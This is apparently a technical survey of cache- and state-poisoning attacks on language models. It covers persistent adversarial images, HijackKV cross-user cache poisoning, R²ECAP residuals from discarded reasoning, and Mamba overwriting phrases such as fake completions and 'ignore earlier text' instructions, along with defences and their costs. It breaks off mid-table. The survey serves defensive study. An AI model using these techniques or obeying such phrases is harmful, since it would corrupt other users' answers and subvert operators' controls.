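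Where the influence is stored depends on when the image was trained to be removed. An image trained for removal after the first turn relies mostly on that turn's cache, which alone produces the target in 76% of cases. An image trained for removal at the trigger question needs both the first turn's cache and the state of the later turns, because neither works more than 20% of the time alone. Deleting the first turn's cache would therefore stop most attacks of the second type, but it wouldn't be a reliable general defence if the later turns kept their state.

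Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference with text alone. The same retained passage steered answers more often when the model had computed that passage's cache after a misleading passage, even though the system had since discarded the misleading one.

### A direction that predicts success

Dobre and colleagues also looked for a sign of the attack in the model's internal representations. They processed each conversation once with the altered image and once with the original, and compared the representations just before the model began its reply to the trigger question. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which is a pattern of change across the representation's numbers, and scored each attack by how far it moved the representation in that direction.

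Successful attacks usually scored higher than failed ones. In conversations of at least 2,800 tokens, the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.90 and 0.95. An AUC of 0.90 means a randomly chosen successful attack scores above a randomly chosen failure 90% of the time. The researchers always tested the direction on photographs that hadn't contributed to it, so it doesn't simply reflect features of individual images.

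Unlike the cache swap, this evidence is correlational. The shift may cause the target reply or only accompany another change that does. The researchers leave it to future work to add or remove the shift and see whether the reply changes. A chatbot operator also couldn't use the score as a detector as it stands, because calculating it requires the original photograph, which the operator wouldn't have. The score was measured only in tests of the stock recommendation.

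### Which systems are exposed

The attacker needs white-box access, because the optimisation calculates how each pixel affects the target reply. Any open model allows such access, but the researchers didn't test whether the persistent images work on models whose weights the attacker can't obtain. The original images transferred to fine-tuned versions of the same model, so it is plausible that the persistent ones would too, but this hasn't been established. The image results also come from only two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the attack works on much larger ones.

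The system also has to keep state computed from the removed input. A chat service that resends the history as text doesn't, because deleting an image from the history forces it to recompute that state. Systems are more exposed if they drop image tokens to save memory, delete individual cache entries, or keep the cache of a summary. In April 2026, Kontonis and colleagues knew of no production serving software with built-in support for the masking they needed, so they added it to an existing program.

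Developers have good reasons to build such systems. Kontonis and colleagues' method reduced peak cache memory by a factor of two to three on most of the models they tested. It also let one server generate 1.75 times as many tokens per second when handling many simultaneous requests.

### Recomputation and its cost

Recomputing the cache without the image closes this channel, because no token in the rebuilt cache has attended to the altered pixels. The cache-swap results support this. With a cache computed without those pixels, the model never produced the target, even when the text came from an attacked conversation.

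The evidence for compaction is less direct. Dobre and colleagues didn't test a system in which the model processes the text of the summary from scratch. The attack should fail in such a system if the summary contains no trace of the target.

Recomputation can also make the model less accurate, because it removes useful information from the cache along with everything else. Kontonis and colleagues measured this on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 66.1% with the summaries' original cache, but only 50.8% when they kept the same summary text and recomputed its keys and values without the hidden reasoning.

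That 15-point drop probably overstates how much accuracy recomputation generally loses, because Kontonis and colleagues had trained the model to work with retained state and then removed that state. Penaloza and colleagues trained separate models with and without recomputation, and the models' final scores were similar on most tasks, including fixing software bugs. A model trained with recomputation from the start may therefore lose little accuracy.

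In their experiments, the main cost of recomputation was computing time. Suppose an agent processes $N$ tokens in total, has room for $B$ tokens in its context, and keeps $r$ of them at each compaction. It has room for $B-r$ new tokens before the next compaction, so it compacts about $N/(B-r)$ times and reprocesses $r$ tokens each time. The number of extra tokens is

$$\frac{N}{B-r}\times r$$

For a session of 32,000 tokens and a context limit of 8,000, the cost depends heavily on how much the agent keeps:

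| Tokens kept at each compaction | Extra tokens processed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 10,700 |
| 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 7,000 | 224,000 |

Keeping the cache avoids all of this work. It made training 1.2 to 11.3 times faster on two sets of text-based games, with the largest gains in the longer sessions. On the software tasks, one compaction method reached its best score in about 32 hours with the cache kept and about 60 hours with recomputation.

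These figures come from training runs that repeatedly compact the context. Removing one suspicious image from a conversation requires only a single pass over the text that follows it, which would be about 40,000 tokens in the longest conversations tested by Dobre and colleagues. An operator could therefore limit the computation by recomputing only when the removed material came from an untrusted source. That would help little for an agent that mostly reads web pages, since nearly everything it removes would be untrusted.

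## Poisoned caches reused for other users' queries

The altered photographs affected later replies within one conversation. Software that serves a model to many customers can also reuse cached keys and values from one customer's request for another's. If an attacker's text shaped the reused cache, that cache can change the answer another user gets, even if that user's own input is clean. Whether this can happen depends on how the software matches stored caches to new requests.

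### Matching a prefix or matching a passage

Prefix caching is the reuse of matching openings that lets a server skip the resent part of a conversation. Serving engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, find the match with hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, gives the calculation for text divided into blocks:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$$

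Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so a change anywhere in the text alters every later fingerprint. The software reuses the cache up to the first mismatch and computes the rest.

Position-independent caching looks up each passage by its own tokens and reuses the stored state wherever that passage appears. This suits assistants that answer from retrieved documents, because the text before a given document often differs from one request to the next.

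Suppose an attacker writes passage A and submits it followed by passage B, a shop's returns policy. The server processes them in order, so the keys and values of B contain information from A. Later, a customer submits B without A, along with a question about refunds.

Suppose the server has stored the state for an attacker's text A followed by a passage B, and a customer then sends a request that starts with B. With prefix caching, the server computes B from scratch because the stored sequence starts with A. It reuses the stored state of B only for requests that also start with A followed by B, and for those requests the state is correct. With position-independent caching, the server matches the tokens of B and reuses the state it computed after A, so the attacker's text influences the customer's answer.

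Zhang and colleagues found that placing different text before a passage changed its cached keys by about 50% and its values by about 25% on average. In a separate test, noise of 20% was enough to alter a model's output. Developers of position-independent caching already knew about this mismatch but treated it as an accuracy problem. They correct it by recomputing typically 10% to 20% of the reused tokens. CacheBlend recomputes the tokens whose keys and values have changed most, while EPIC recomputes the first few tokens of each passage.

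### HijackKV

In HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker is an ordinary user of a service that shares a position-independent cache between customers. The attacker can't read or edit the cache or add text to anyone else's request. They choose a passage that other people are likely to use, put a short optimised prefix before it, and submit both. The server stores the passage's state, which the prefix has altered, and this affects the next person whose request reuses it.

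The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 200 questions from each of four datasets, two of them medical. The attacker had white-box access to a local copy of the model. The poisoned passage made up 30% of the victim's context. The systems that recomputed part of the cache did so for 10% of the reused tokens.

The paper's headline success rate of 94% matches the average rate at which the model's answer changed in any way. On average, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 90% of cases. The 90% figure is better evidence that the attacker controlled the answer, because reusing a cache can change answers even without an attack. On one dataset, reuse with no attack and no recomputation lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 58%.

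A random prefix never produced the chosen answer, so the attack depends on what the prefix contains. Optimising the prefix helps greatly but isn't essential, since one that stated false information in ordinary language produced the chosen answer in 23.5% of cases.

The researchers then varied the conditions for prefixes optimised on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Condition | Attacker's chosen answer, average |
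|---|---|
| Standard setting | 92% |
| Poisoned passage is only 10% of the context | 67% |
| Half of the reused tokens recomputed | 39% |
| 1,024 unrelated tokens before the question | 55% |
| 2,048 unrelated tokens before the question | 47% |
| Same prefix used against Llama-3.3-70B | 37% |

Each average covers several recomputation methods. Every row except the one for half of the tokens also includes a system that is easier to attack because it recomputes nothing.

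The attack still succeeded 94% of the time across five rephrasings of each victim's question. The prefix transferred less reliably to other models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the answer changed in 75% of cases but matched the attacker's choice in only 37%. On two much smaller models, it changed in about 90% of cases but matched the attacker's choice in about 13%.

These rates assume that the poisoned state is already in the cache and that the victim's request reuses it. The attack may fail because a popular passage already has an unpoisoned entry, or because nobody requests an obscure one again. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the attack most practical for moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files. An attacker can test whether a passage is cached by timing the server's reply, and a single query gave the right answer 81% of the time. But that query may store an unpoisoned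 copy of the passage and block the attack.

### Where this kind of reuse is available

The default caches of the main open-source engines aren't vulnerable to HijackKV. vLLM and SGLang use prefix caching, and *MiniPIC* (2026) notes that unmodified vLLM can't reuse documents outside the matching prefix. *MiniPIC* adds this ability with fewer than 100 lines of code, so an operator could introduce the weakness with a small change. *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching* (2026) classes the commercial context caching of Gemini and DeepSeek as prefix-based.

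LMCache, open-source software that stores caches from vLLM and SGLang, offers position-independent reuse as an option. According to *LMCache* (2025), it shares caches across queries and engines. Operators have to select the position-independent mode when they start the server, and it can then reuse any repeated passage, according to the documentation page LMCache's *CacheBlend*. Unified Cache Management, another open-source cache manager, also supports the method (UCM's *CacheBlend*).

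Zhang and colleagues tested HijackKV only offline, not on a live service. The attack needs position-independent reuse and a cache shared between unrelated customers. They name LMCache as a commercial platform with position-independent reuse, but they don't identify a public service that meets both conditions. Before publishing, they reported their findings to the founders of a startup that sells this kind of caching.

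### R²ECAP: influence from discarded reasoning

Some systems store the cached state of the model's own answers and retrieve it when a similar question arrives, which can improve later answers as well as save computation. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues described R²ECAP, an attack on such a system. The attack needs only black-box access through the chat interface.

The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning, $R_1$, to an answer, $R_2$, that contains the attacker's target. The system then discards $R_1$ and its cache entries and stores $R_2$ for other users. As with the hidden photographs, the keys and values of $R_2$ may still carry the influence of $R_1$. The researchers define the residual as

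$$\Delta_{R_2} = C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} - C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$$

where $C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2}$ is the cache of the answer computed after the discarded reasoning and $C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$ is the cache of the same answer computed alone. They align both caches to the same token positions before comparing them, so the residual doesn't simply reflect a change of position.

They tested R²ECAP on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The target was a particular wrong option in GPQA and, in the programming tasks, code that ran but did the wrong thing, such as sorting a list in descending instead of ascending order. The table gives the success rate when the victim asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, followed by the rate for related questions.

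| Model | GPQA, exact → related | MBPP, exact → related | BigCodeBench, exact → related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% → 24% | 57% → 44% | 61% → 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | 79% → 22% | 71% → 46% | 77% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 20% | 40% → 37% | 67% → 22% |

The exact-question tests supplied the poisoned cache directly, so they show its effect once the system has selected it. In the tests with related questions, the system itself chose the three most similar stored answers. Success ranged from 16% to 46%, but the GPQA results are close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so they are weak evidence that the attack carries over to other science questions. The programming results are more convincing because those victims' tasks called for the same kind of code change.

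The store in these tests appears to have contained only poisoned answers. In a real system, poisoned answers would compete for retrieval with legitimate ones, as malicious records do in an agent's saved memory. The attacker would also have to get the model to write a suitable $R_1$ and $R_2$. In a separate test, the researchers' method succeeded within 20 calls to the model in 91% of trials when the conversation needed two model responses, but in only 27% when it needed three.

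Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on the same tasks with a limited optimisation budget. R²ECAP did better in eight of nine comparisons and took about 10 seconds to prepare an example, compared with about 800 for HijackKV. All three models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger or newer ones.

### How much comes from the residual

The retained answer contains the attacker's target in plain text, which could influence a later reply even without the residual, so the 79% figure measures the combined effect of the text and the residual. With the text held fixed, $C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2}$ produced the target more often than $C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$ on every model and dataset. The gap was widest on the programming tasks, but the researchers don't quantify it in their discussion.

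Another comparison suggests that the text matters a great deal. When the attacker supplied misleading reasoning but didn't make the retained answer contain the target, the attack's success rate on the programming tasks fell to between 0% and 12%. On GPQA, it was between 13% and 29%, again close to guessing.

The clearest test of the residual used a retained passage that specified neither of two possible targets. The researchers wrote two versions of the discarded text, differing only in the target. They then applied the difference between the resulting caches to a newly computed cache and measured whether Qwen2.5-7B's preference moved towards the matching target. It did in 83 of 96 pairs, which came from 24 scenarios with four prompt designs each.

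The residual can therefore carry information about a specific target that the retained text lacks, but the effect was often modest. The median shift was 0.34 in log odds, so the odds favouring a target over its rival were about 1.4 times as high with the target's residual as with the rival's. The average shift was about 0.1 for arithmetic and 1.6 for yes-or-no inference. The test measured only relative preference, so it doesn't show how often the residual alone would change a written answer.

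The researchers also tested whether a filter would keep the retained answers out of the store. A 2023 classifier trained to detect prompt injection flagged only 1% of them. Like the false entries that screening missed in Aegis, the answers contain errors and don't need to contain instructions. Running tests on stored code might catch some faulty answers that an injection detector misses. The 1% figure comes from a single classifier that examined only $R_2$.

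Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting the user's prompt and all the reasoning before storing a cache. This exposes the misleading text to the filter but requires more moderation. An operator could also recompute the answer's cache without the reasoning, with the drawbacks already described for retained state. That would remove the residual but leave the false answer in place.

### Recomputing more of a reused passage

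Recomputing more of the reused cache makes HijackKV less successful but gives up much of the speed that reuse provides. Zhang and colleagues tested choosing the tokens to recompute either by combining the CacheBlend and EPIC rules or by selecting tokens that received high attention from the user's question. Overhead is relative to recomputing 20% with the combined rule.

| Share recomputed | Combined rule: attack success | Combined rule: cost | Attention rule: attack success | Attention rule: cost |
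|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13% | 4.02 |

At the lower settings, the attention rule gives better protection for only slightly more computation. Neither rule eliminates the attack even at 80%. An attacker can also include recomputation when optimising the prefix, which raised success by up to 19 points in the researchers' tests.

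Deleting cache entries worked less well. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time after two existing defences, RobustKV and CachePrune, removed up to half of the entries. It succeeded 97% of the time after ordinary cache compression, because compression keeps the entries that most influence the output, including the poisoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse a passage if recomputing its keys and values changes them too much. They don't report testing this rule. A useful threshold may be hard to set, because in their own measurements, different preceding text normally causes large changes.

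### Returning to exact prefixes

Reusing cached state only when the prefix matches exactly blocks HijackKV, because any state the victim reuses comes from text that is also in the victim's request. This assumes the software identifies matches correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite separate work on attacks that would break this assumption by engineering collisions between cache keys.

The cost depends on what the service does. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Nebula*, calculated the largest share of input tokens that each method could reuse on six public workloads:

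| Workload | Exact prefixes | Any matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions, doc2dial | 3% | 100% |
| Document questions, QuAC | 3% | 88% |
| Document questions, RAGPulse | 32% | 72% |
| Coding agent | 95% | 97% |
| Retail agent using tools | 93% | 97% |
| Several agents writing software | 78% | 97% |

A service that answers questions from documents could lose most of its cache reuse if it went back to reusing only exact prefixes. A single coding agent would lose little, because each request mostly repeats the previous one and adds text at the end. These are theoretical limits, and position-independent methods still have to recompute some of what they reuse.

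Even an agent with a high average cache hit rate can slow down sharply when something changes near the start of its context. *Irminsul* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) cites operators' reports of waits of 10 to 16 seconds for the first token in such cases, for content that hadn't itself changed. For document-based services, *EPIC* (2024) reports that position-independent reuse produced the first token up to eight times faster than existing systems and raised throughput up to sevenfold. An operator who goes back to reusing only exact prefixes would give up such gains.

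A service can avoid some of this loss by processing each shared document alone before storing it, so that the document's state can't contain anything from an attacker's preceding text. The Nebula system does this for marked passages that aren't yet in the cache, and can process several in parallel. Liu and colleagues designed it for speed, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HijackKV is less applicable to systems that encode passages independently. A document whose own text carries the attack would still be harmful.

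### Separate caches for each user

An operator can also keep position-independent reuse but stop users from sharing a cache. Addagada describes how to do this for prefix caching by adding a secret value for each user, called a salt, to the first fingerprint:

$$h_0 = H(\sigma_p \parallel \text{block}_0)$$

$\sigma_p$ is the salt for user $p$, and $\parallel$ joins it to the first block. Since every later fingerprint depends on the first, two users who submit identical text get different fingerprints throughout and can't reuse each other's entries. vLLM offers this as a setting called cache_salt. A position-independent cache would need the salt in every passage's key, because it doesn't link each passage to the text before it.

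When users don't share a cache, responses start more slowly because the model must compute shared text again for each user. On Qwen2.5-7B with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token without a cached copy and 32.8 with one. Each user still gets the faster response when repeating their own text.

For prefix caches, he proposes adding the salt only where users' texts begin to differ, so that everyone can still share a common opening such as the developer's instructions. Extrapolating from the two measured times, he estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds when 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are in common, which keeps 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 tokens in common, the share of time saved falls to 63%. He designed the method to prevent users from learning about one another's prompts through response times, and tested that defence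 in simulation. He did not test it against poisoning attacks, so its value against them is inferred from the way it separates users' cache entries.

Cache separation also depends on the provider knowing who each user is. A gateway such as OpenRouter sends many customers' requests to a model provider under one organisation's credentials, so a provider that separates caches by organisation may treat all those customers as one. *CacheProbe* (2026) recommends passing a distinct identifier for each user and having the provider partition the cache by that identifier. OpenAI's prompt_cache_key setting doesn't guarantee this partitioning, because it only influences which server handles a request, and different users' requests can still reach the same server.

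A separate cache for each user would not stop a poisoned web page from affecting the same user later. If an agent read the page before a trusted company document, a position-independent cache could store the document's altered state and reuse it in another of that user's sessions. HijackKV tests attacks between users, so we don't know how likely this same-user attack is. Exact-prefix matching would prevent it, as would processing the company document alone.

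## Overwriting the recurrent state of Mamba models

A recurrent model keeps everything it has read in one fixed-size state, so an attacker can use new input to erase earlier information as well as add to it. An overwriting phrase is a short input that erases this information, and it doesn't need to give the model a new task. The attack succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about the text before the phrase.

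### How Mamba updates its state

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks, each with its own recurrent state. When a block processes token $t$, it computes

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the block's input for the current token, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state the block keeps, $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the new input it writes, and $C_t$ sets how it reads the state.

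The gate is a positive number $\Delta_t$, called the step size, which the block computes from $x_t$. For each component of the state, the share kept is

$$\bar{a}_t = e^{\Delta_t a}$$

where $a$ is a negative number fixed in training. A step size near zero keeps almost all of the old state and writes almost nothing. A high step size, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, nearly resets the state in favour of the current token.

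The simplest case shows the trade-off most clearly. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the design, proves that with a single-component state and $a = -1$, the update reduces to the gate of older recurrent networks:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

The gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so a block that writes 90% of the new input keeps 10% of the old state. In a full model, these two fractions are less tightly linked because the components have different values of $a$ and the model also learns $\bar{B}_t$.

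The gate depends only on $x_t$, so how much of the old state the block overwrites doesn't depend directly on what that state contains. In the first block, $x_t$ mostly reflects the current token and its close neighbours. In later blocks, $x_t$ also reflects some earlier context, because it is computed from the output of earlier blocks.

### How quickly earlier input fades

Each new token multiplies what remains of an earlier one by another keep factor. The share of token $s$'s contribution that is left at token $t$ is

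$$\prod_{j=s+1}^{t} \bar{a}_j = e^{\,a\,(\Delta_{s+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)}$$

If the factor is the same at every step, small differences in it have large effects over a long text:

| Keep factor | Left after 50 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | almost nothing | 7 tokens |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.999 | 95% | 37% | 693 tokens |

*Sessa* (2026) proves that the influence of earlier input on a Mamba block fades exponentially unless the block can keep its step size near zero for long stretches. A trained model can do this for only some components, so one state can hold both short-lived and long-lived information.

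The formula depends only on the sum of the step sizes. With $a = -1$, a keep factor of 0.9 corresponds to a step size of about 0.105, so the step sizes of 50 such tokens add up to about 5.3. A single token with a step size of 5.3 would erase just as much. An overwriting phrase relies on tokens with large step sizes.

In a transformer, a token that receives little attention at one step may receive a lot at a later one. Mamba's gating instead multiplies successive terms, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) points out. Once one of those terms is close to zero, everything before it contributes little to any later token.

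### Adding to the state and erasing from it

An attacker might want an injected span, such as a false account number, to remain in the state until the model uses it. For this to work, the model has to write the span into its state and keep it there while processing everything that follows. The attacker chooses the words of the span but usually not the later text, and each later token fades the span just as it fades legitimate content. At a keep factor of 0.99 per token, a thousand tokens of ordinary conversation would remove nearly all of it.

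To erase earlier information, the attacker needs only the right step sizes on the tokens of the phrase itself. The equations therefore suggest that erasing information is easier than planting information that persists, but in practice a trained model might keep its step size low after an instruction that looks important. Published measurements of how long an injected instruction survives in a purely recurrent state are hard to find. The experiments below all concern erasure or its effect on an instruction placed directly after the phrase.

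### The contraction argument

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester argue in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (January 2026, later revised) that a short phrase can overwrite most of a Mamba model's recurrent state. They call the attack hidden state poisoning, "hidden state" being another name for the recurrent state.

Suppose that every token in some set shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, with $\rho$ below 1. After $L$ such tokens, what remains of the old state is at most $\rho^L \lVert h \rVert$, where $\lVert h \rVert$ is its original size. Let $m$ be the largest contribution that any token in the set writes, and let the phrase end with that token. The new contribution is then larger than the remains of the old state once

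$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h \rVert / m)}{-\log \rho}$$

If the old state is 100 times as large as the final contribution, a phrase with $\rho = 0.5$ needs 7 tokens. With $\rho = 0.9$ it needs 44, and with $\rho = 0.999$ it needs 4,603. Every token shrinks the state a little, so ordinary text eventually overwrites it too. The attack depends on finding tokens that shrink the state unusually fast, including its slowest-fading component, which determines $\rho$.

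The old state can also become much smaller than the new contribution and still be readable. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token nonsense strings and compared the state after an abstract plus the string with the state after the string alone. The best string gave a cosine similarity of 0.997. Even then, the component of the first state perpendicular to the second is about 8% of the first state's length, and it may carry information about the abstract.

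They then used white-box access to optimise strings against the output of Mamba's first block. Most of these strings did less damage to the model's answers than plain English phrases did, even though they changed the first block more thoroughly. Overwriting the first block is therefore not enough to explain the attack.

### RoBench-25

To measure the damage, Le Mercier and colleagues built RoBench-25, which tests whether a model can still answer questions about a text after processing an overwriting phrase. It uses 120 abstracts from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, chosen because they were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each abstract has one question whose answer is true and one whose answer is false. Each prompt contains the abstract, the phrase, up to six unrelated abstracts, and the question, in that order.

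The researchers wrote seven phrases in ordinary language, which an attacker could use without access to the model's weights. Several are fake completions, text that imitates an answer from the model so that the earlier task appears to be finished. The score measures skill above guessing. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the score is

$$\max(0,\; 2p - 1)$$

so 0 means guessing and 1 means that every answer is right.

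Mamba-2.8B, a pure Mamba model without instruction tuning, scored only 0.242 without an attack, or 62% correct answers. The seven phrases lowered the score by 62% on average, to about 0.09, or 55% correct. The drop was statistically significant for five of the phrases, but not for a plain instruction to ignore what came before or a fake spam alert.

The table gives the scores for six of the phrases when the prompt contained six unrelated abstracts. The last column shows the scores when the prompt also contained a reminder, just before the question, to recall the abstract with a given title.

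| Phrase | No reminder | Reminder before the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.275 |
| Plain instruction to ignore earlier text | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| Fake spam verdict and a request to forget | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Fake answer about having to forget | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Fake notice of lost memory and an error | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| Fake answer claiming to have no memory | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| Fake answer calling the text dangerous | 0.025 | 0.150 |

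Le Mercier and colleagues describe the overwriting as irreversible, but much of the information appears to have survived, judging by the last column. Any details that Mamba uses after the reminder must still be in its state. For the five effective phrases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.13 with the reminder, while the clean score rose by only 0.03. The evidence is limited because each score comes from 240 questions and has a standard error of about 0.06.

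### A scoring fault

The seventh phrase, the fake spam alert, at first appeared to be the most effective because Mamba scored zero with it in every version of the prompt. A fault in the scoring software caused these zeros. The software removed the prompt from the output by counting characters, and this phrase shifted the count by one, so every answer lost its first letter and "rue" and "alse" were marked wrong. With the answers recovered properly, Mamba got 59.7% right after the alert, compared with 61.5% without an attack.

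The same fault skewed an automated search for stronger phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, propose phrases and gave it the resulting scores. Of the 146 phrases tried on Mamba, 38 scored close to zero only because of the fault.

The other 108 phrases had modest effects. The strongest, a fake answer saying that the model had deleted the preceding text as unsafe, lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A matching sentence saying that the model had safely kept the text still lowered it by 5.4 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from imitating an answer, not from the request to forget. This fits the overwriting account, in which a phrase can erase the state regardless of its meaning. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model processes the prompt as if the question-answering task had ended or the format were different.

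### The transformer controls

The comparison with transformers doesn't settle which explanation is right. The matched control was Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same parameter count, training data and 2,048-token context window. Its clean score was only 0.033, or about 52% correct, so it had almost no skill to lose. Some phrases appeared to improve its answers.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested three more capable transformers, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. The phrases affected none of them once the scoring fault was accounted for. These models can do the task, so they are better evidence that the phrases don't affect transformers in general. But unlike Mamba-2.8B, they were instruction-tuned, which may have taught them to stick to the user's question when a document contains a fake answer. An instruction-tuned Mamba model that scored well without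 an attack would make a fairer comparison.

### The two-stage account

Because damage to the first block doesn't predict wrong answers, Le Mercier and colleagues looked for a predictor in later blocks. They measured the size of each block's output at the token just after the phrase. In blocks 28 to 37 of Mamba's 64, larger outputs went with lower scores. The correlation was strongest in block 29, at −0.97.

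They conclude that the phrase saturates the state in the first block and that the middle blocks then amplify the disturbance. Other researchers have found that Mamba assembles factual information in its middle layers, so damage there could prevent later blocks from recovering a fact. If this is right, an operator could detect an attack by monitoring the size of these outputs.

The correlation depends heavily on the scoring fault. It covers eight conditions (seven phrases and no phrase), and the fake spam alert has both the largest block-29 output and the erroneous score of zero. Calculating the correlation from the published outputs and the scores with the reminder reproduces the −0.97 when that zero is included. Without the alert, the correlation across the other seven conditions is about −0.94. Using the alert's corrected accuracy, averaged over all versions of the prompt, weakens the correlation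 to about −0.5.

A monitor based on block 29 would therefore give its strongest warning for a phrase that barely harms the model. The researchers also picked these ten blocks out of 64 because they correlated best with the scores, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. They didn't test the two-stage account directly by reducing the outputs of the middle blocks and checking whether the answers recovered.

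### Mamba-2

Mamba-2, the next version of the architecture, groups the components of its state into heads, and all components within a head share one keep factor:

$$\bar{A}_t = \alpha_t I$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $I$ is the identity matrix. The contraction argument applies unchanged. A single small $\alpha_t$ shrinks a whole head at once, which helps the attacker, but the phrase has to do this in many heads at the same token.

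Mamba-2-2.7B scored 0.117, or about 56% correct, without an attack. Of the seven original phrases, three reduced the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, while the fake spam alert seemed to raise it to 0.267.

The search with Gemini then found much more damaging phrases. Of the 95 phrases Le Mercier and colleagues tried, 37 brought the score to zero, which they describe as total collapse. All 37 were fake completions. The model started at 56% and guessing gives 50%, so a collapse to guessing is a loss of about six points. The score can't go below zero, so any phrase that reduces the model to guessing has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero.

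As with the first Mamba, the apparent speaker mattered more than the meaning of the phrase. A remark about sunny weather scored 0.083 when it imitated the model's answer and 0.175 when it imitated a user message. With 240 questions, this gap could be chance. If the gap is real, how fast the words themselves shrink the state doesn't easily explain it, because the two versions differ only in the label.

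### Other recurrent designs

RWKV, another recurrent family, also compresses the past into a state of fixed size, which limits its recall of earlier tokens in the same way, according to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025). Its exposure to overwriting probably depends on the version. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the 2023 update as

$$a_i = e^{-w} a_{i-1} + e^{k_i} v_i, \qquad b_i = e^{-w} b_{i-1} + e^{k_i}$$

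The model reads its memory roughly as $a_i / b_i$, a weighted average of the values $v_i$. The decay rate $w$ is a learned constant, so an input cannot erase the state by making it decay faster, as it can in Mamba.

An attacker might still be able to dominate the average. A token whose key $k_i$ is 5 higher than the others gets about 148 times the weight of each of the others. All entries then fade at the same rate, so the text before that token never regains its share, and only new text can reduce the token's dominance. It is an open question whether ordinary words can produce such keys in a trained model.

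The equations in *HyLiFormer* (2025), a paper on recognising human movement, show that RWKV-6 computes its decay from the input at every step. The contraction argument could therefore apply to RWKV-6, and also to gated linear attention, a family of models whose gating closely resembles Mamba's. Published tests of overwriting phrases on either design are hard to find.

### Hybrid models on RoBench-25

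Hybrid models matter more in practice than pure Mamba because companies build them at much larger sizes. Their attention layers keep an entry for every token, so they may be able to recover information that a phrase has erased from the recurrent layers.

Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, is a demanding test because seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba. It scored at least 0.99 with each of the seven phrases, with or without a warning or reminder in the prompt. This suggests that a small share of attention layers can protect recall, though instruction tuning may also have helped.

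Le Mercier and colleagues nevertheless claim that the vulnerability persists in Jamba. Their evidence from RoBench-25 is one phrase from their white-box search, which reduced Jamba's score to zero. The phrase contained a special token that marks the end of a document in training data. It also reduced Pythia's score to zero, although Pythia has no recurrent state to overwrite. They accept that the failure probably has mixed causes, since special tokens can also disrupt attention.

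Both results are less clear than they look. Pythia's score was already near zero, so its collapse is weak evidence that the phrase harms transformers, and the three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the phrase. In the revised paper, the researchers say the scoring fault caused Mamba's zero for the special token alone, but they don't say whether they rescored Jamba's answers to the full phrase.

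Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid from Nvidia with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, was also largely resistant. It scored 0.892 without an attack, between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the phrases, and 0.958 with the special token alone. Only the fake spam alert lowered its score, to 0.683. The fault in the scoring software normally pushed scores to zero, so it doesn't readily explain this drop. The researchers haven't yet searched for phrases that target Nemotron specifically.

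### Combining a phrase with an injected instruction

An overwriting phrase could also help an attacker by weakening the user's request before an injected instruction arrives. To test this, Le Mercier and colleagues used an existing benchmark in which injected instructions direct the model to do a different task from the one the user requested. They used three of its datasets, which cover sentiment analysis, spam detection and recognising duplicate sentences.

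The simplest attack inserts the new instruction with nothing before it. The others add special formatting characters, an instruction to ignore the earlier text, a fake completion, or all three together. The table gives average attack success on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
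| Formatting characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
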